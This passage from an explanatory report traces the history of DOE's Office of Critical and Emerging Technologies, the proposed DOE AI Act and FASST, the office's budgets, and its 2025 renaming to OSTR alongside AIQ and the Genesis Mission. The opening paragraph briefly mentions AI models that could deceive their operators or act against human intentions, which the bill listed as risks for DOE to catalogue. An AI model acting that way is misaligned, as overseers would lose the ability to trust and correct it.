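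The original bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. At least eight AI centers at the national laboratories would each have received $30 million a year or more. DOE would also have had to list AI risks relevant to its work, including models that could deceive their operators, act against human intentions or help someone design a nuclear weapon. The bill only authorized the spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

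The bill would also have written CET into law, so the office would no longer have depended on an executive order. The Secretary of Energy would have had to send Congress a review of DOE's investments and shortcomings in emerging technologies, with a five-year budget projection, and update the review every two years. This would have filled a gap, because Fu had found it hard to say how many AI projects DOE had. The bill would have required CET's director to coordinate and collaborate with other offices, but it gave the director no control over their budgets.

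The Senate committee sent an amended version, which kept the provision on CET, to the full Senate on November 21, 2024. By then the election was over and that Congress had six weeks left. The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). A separate bill from the same year, which would have provided $300 million annually from 2025 to 2030, is also defunct, according to a machine-generated summary at AGORA.

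Meanwhile, CET had asked the public how DOE should carry out FASST. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) came out on the day of Fu's testimony, with comments due by November 11. CET reopened the comment period on December 13, according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). That was five weeks before the administration that had proposed FASST left office.

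### Quantum science, biotechnology and microelectronics

CET was supposed to cover four fields, but it had few results to report in the other three. Fu's testimony has a long passage on quantum science, almost all of it about what other parts of DOE had done. The Office of Science had set up five quantum research centers in fiscal 2020, at a cost of $575 million over five years, and the NNSA was investing in quantum computing for its national security work. In the summer of 2024, DOE agreed to coordinate quantum computing research with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. CET may have helped arrange this, but Fu didn't credit it with any specific role.

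She named biotechnology and microelectronics only in her opening remarks. The hearing was about computing and cybersecurity, which explains why she otherwise left out biotechnology, but not really why she said so little about microelectronics. Latitude Media's article on CET's first year mentions all four fields, but its two examples of the office's work are the grid report and FASST.

AI clearly took most of the office's attention, but there is no sign that CET dropped projects in its other fields to make room for it. A small staff would naturally have started with AI because the AI order set deadlines in CET's first months. DOE's main deadline under the biotechnology order had passed before the office opened, and quantum research already had well-funded programs of its own.

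### An office without a budget

In its fiscal 2025 budget justification, DOE requested $5 million and eight full-time-equivalent staff for CET's coordination work, compared with about $1.9 billion for research on the technologies themselves.

Congress provided nothing for CET in fiscal 2024 or 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Critical and Emerging Technology*, the office's chapter in the 2026 budget request. The zero for 2024 is unsurprising, since DOE had written that year's request before CET existed. For 2026, the Trump administration asked for $2 million and six full-time-equivalent staff. *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps*, the equivalent chapter for 2027, lists no enacted funds for 2026, so Congress appears to have provided nothing again. Even AITO had received $1 million a year near its end.

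The 2026 chapter doesn't explain how DOE had paid CET's staff until then, but it includes a plan to supplement permanent employees with "detailees," people on loan from program offices and laboratories. DOE probably relied on detailees from the start, perhaps with some money from the under secretary's office, where Fu had been an adviser. The Office of Policy's part in the grid notice is consistent with this. Borrowed staff are cheap, but their home offices can call them back, and CET probably could not have built up expertise in four fields this way.

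### The change of administration

At a conference shortly after the 2024 election, Fu described CET as "the growth of that prior effort to technologies beyond AI," according to Latitude Media. The prior effort was AITO, the AI office founded under the first Trump administration, so Fu was presenting CET as its successor. She was well placed to know, but Trump had promised to revoke the order behind CET, and linking CET to an office from his own administration was an obvious way to defend it. She was also describing the offices' purpose, and didn't claim that AITO's staff or money had moved to CET.

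Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but CET survived. The 2026 budget request cited the law that established DOE as the basis for CET's work, and DOE's AI strategy, published in September 2025, still listed CET among the offices with AI work. The new administration described the office's remit more narrowly, however. The request names AI and quantum science as CET's responsibilities but groups everything else under "other critical and emerging technologies."

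The name AITO also reappeared in 2025 on a web page about a planned Scientific Superintelligence Lab. The lab would collect data from all 17 national laboratories, train open-source models on it and explore "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI and robots run experiments. The Department of Energy said the team had four members, including Ritankar Das, a chief technology officer who had founded a group of AI companies, and former employees of Waymo and DeepMind.

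The page is weak evidence that DOE had formally reopened AITO. It gives no budget and cites no law or order, and its contact details begin with "The Office of Placeholder." It also says an "Office of Scientific Superintelligence" centrally coordinates this work across DOE, although the 2026 budget request gave CET the main responsibility for coordinating AI. According to press and law-firm accounts, DOE's organization charts of January and November 2025 do not include the revived AITO among the under secretary for science's offices. It could have belonged to another part of the department, or it may never have been more than a small team with a plan.

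### The 2025 reorganization

DOE announced a major reorganization on November 20, 2025. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) says that CET "is now" OSTR, and *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025) also treats the change as a renaming. But FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* describes OSTR as a new office and suggests that some of CET's functions may have gone to another new office, the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ). DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions.

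The budget documents suggest that OSTR is CET renamed. OSTR's account code is "TAS_NEW_CET," and much of its 2027 chapter repeats CET's 2026 chapter word for word. Both chapters budget $230,000 in salary and benefits per employee. The 2027 chapter attributes the higher costs to the "establishment of office," which probably refers to the office's first separate budget, not its creation. DOE had given almost the same explanation for CET's costs in the 2026 request, when CET was already more than a year old.

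OSTR still coordinates work on emerging technologies across DOE, and it has the important new task of writing technology roadmaps. Its staff are to look ahead for promising technologies, consult people inside and outside the department, and then set priorities and benchmarks and divide the work. A roadmap for quantum computing might, for instance, assign basic research to the Office of Science and set a date by which a machine should solve a useful problem. DOE wants the roadmaps to inform its investments, which could give OSTR more influence than CET had, but the chapter doesn't require program offices to follow them.

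OSTR's director, whom the chapter doesn't name, is also DOE's deputy chief AI officer. This means the same person no longer holds both the directorship and DOE's top AI post, as Fu did. DOE requested $3 million and eight full-time-equivalent staff for the office in fiscal 2027.

The reorganization also made coordination harder in one respect. DOE had CET report to an under secretary because that official oversaw the Office of Science and most of the applied energy offices. The offices for nuclear energy and electricity have since moved to a different under secretary, and most of the renewable energy programs now report directly to the Energy Secretary. OSTR still reports to the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, who oversees 13 of the 17 laboratories but fewer of the offices OSTR is supposed to bring together.

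### AIQ and the Genesis Mission

FedScoop was partly right about AIQ, which took over a subject central to CET's work but has a very different job. AIQ is a program office responsible for delivering the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI-for-science program, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*. DOE requested $1.2 billion for AIQ in fiscal 2027, 400 times its request for OSTR, mainly to support AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. AIQ had no enacted funding for 2026.

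Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that basic quantum research would stay in the Office of Science, while AIQ would help companies deliver working quantum technology (Zhang, 2025, *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*). Representative Bill Foster asked him for past and projected headcounts for every office, to check that each had real capacity and not "just that there's a place on the org chart." AIQ's budget chapter, published later, lists no employees and names no head.

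The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) identifies Gil as the program's director at DOE. The department's *Office of the Under Secretary for Science* lists AIQ as one of five offices he oversees. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, four days after DOE announced the reorganization. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting DOE's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data.

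Genesis has a lot in common with FASST, which would also have combined the laboratories' data and computers to build AI for science, energy and national security. It also covers much of what the Scientific Superintelligence Lab was meant to do. These similarities suggest that the main idea CET had promoted outlasted the bill, the executive order and the office's name. They don't prove that DOE reused CET's plans, since many people were proposing such programs by then.

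Genesis has also progressed much further than FASST did. In July 2026, DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. By October 2026, Genesis had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

DOE started Genesis without the large new appropriation that FASST would have needed. Most of the funding for research teams came from DOE's regular budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already funding, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA. Using existing funds let DOE move quickly, but it also meant that Genesis could compete with other research for the same money. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to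 the program, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).
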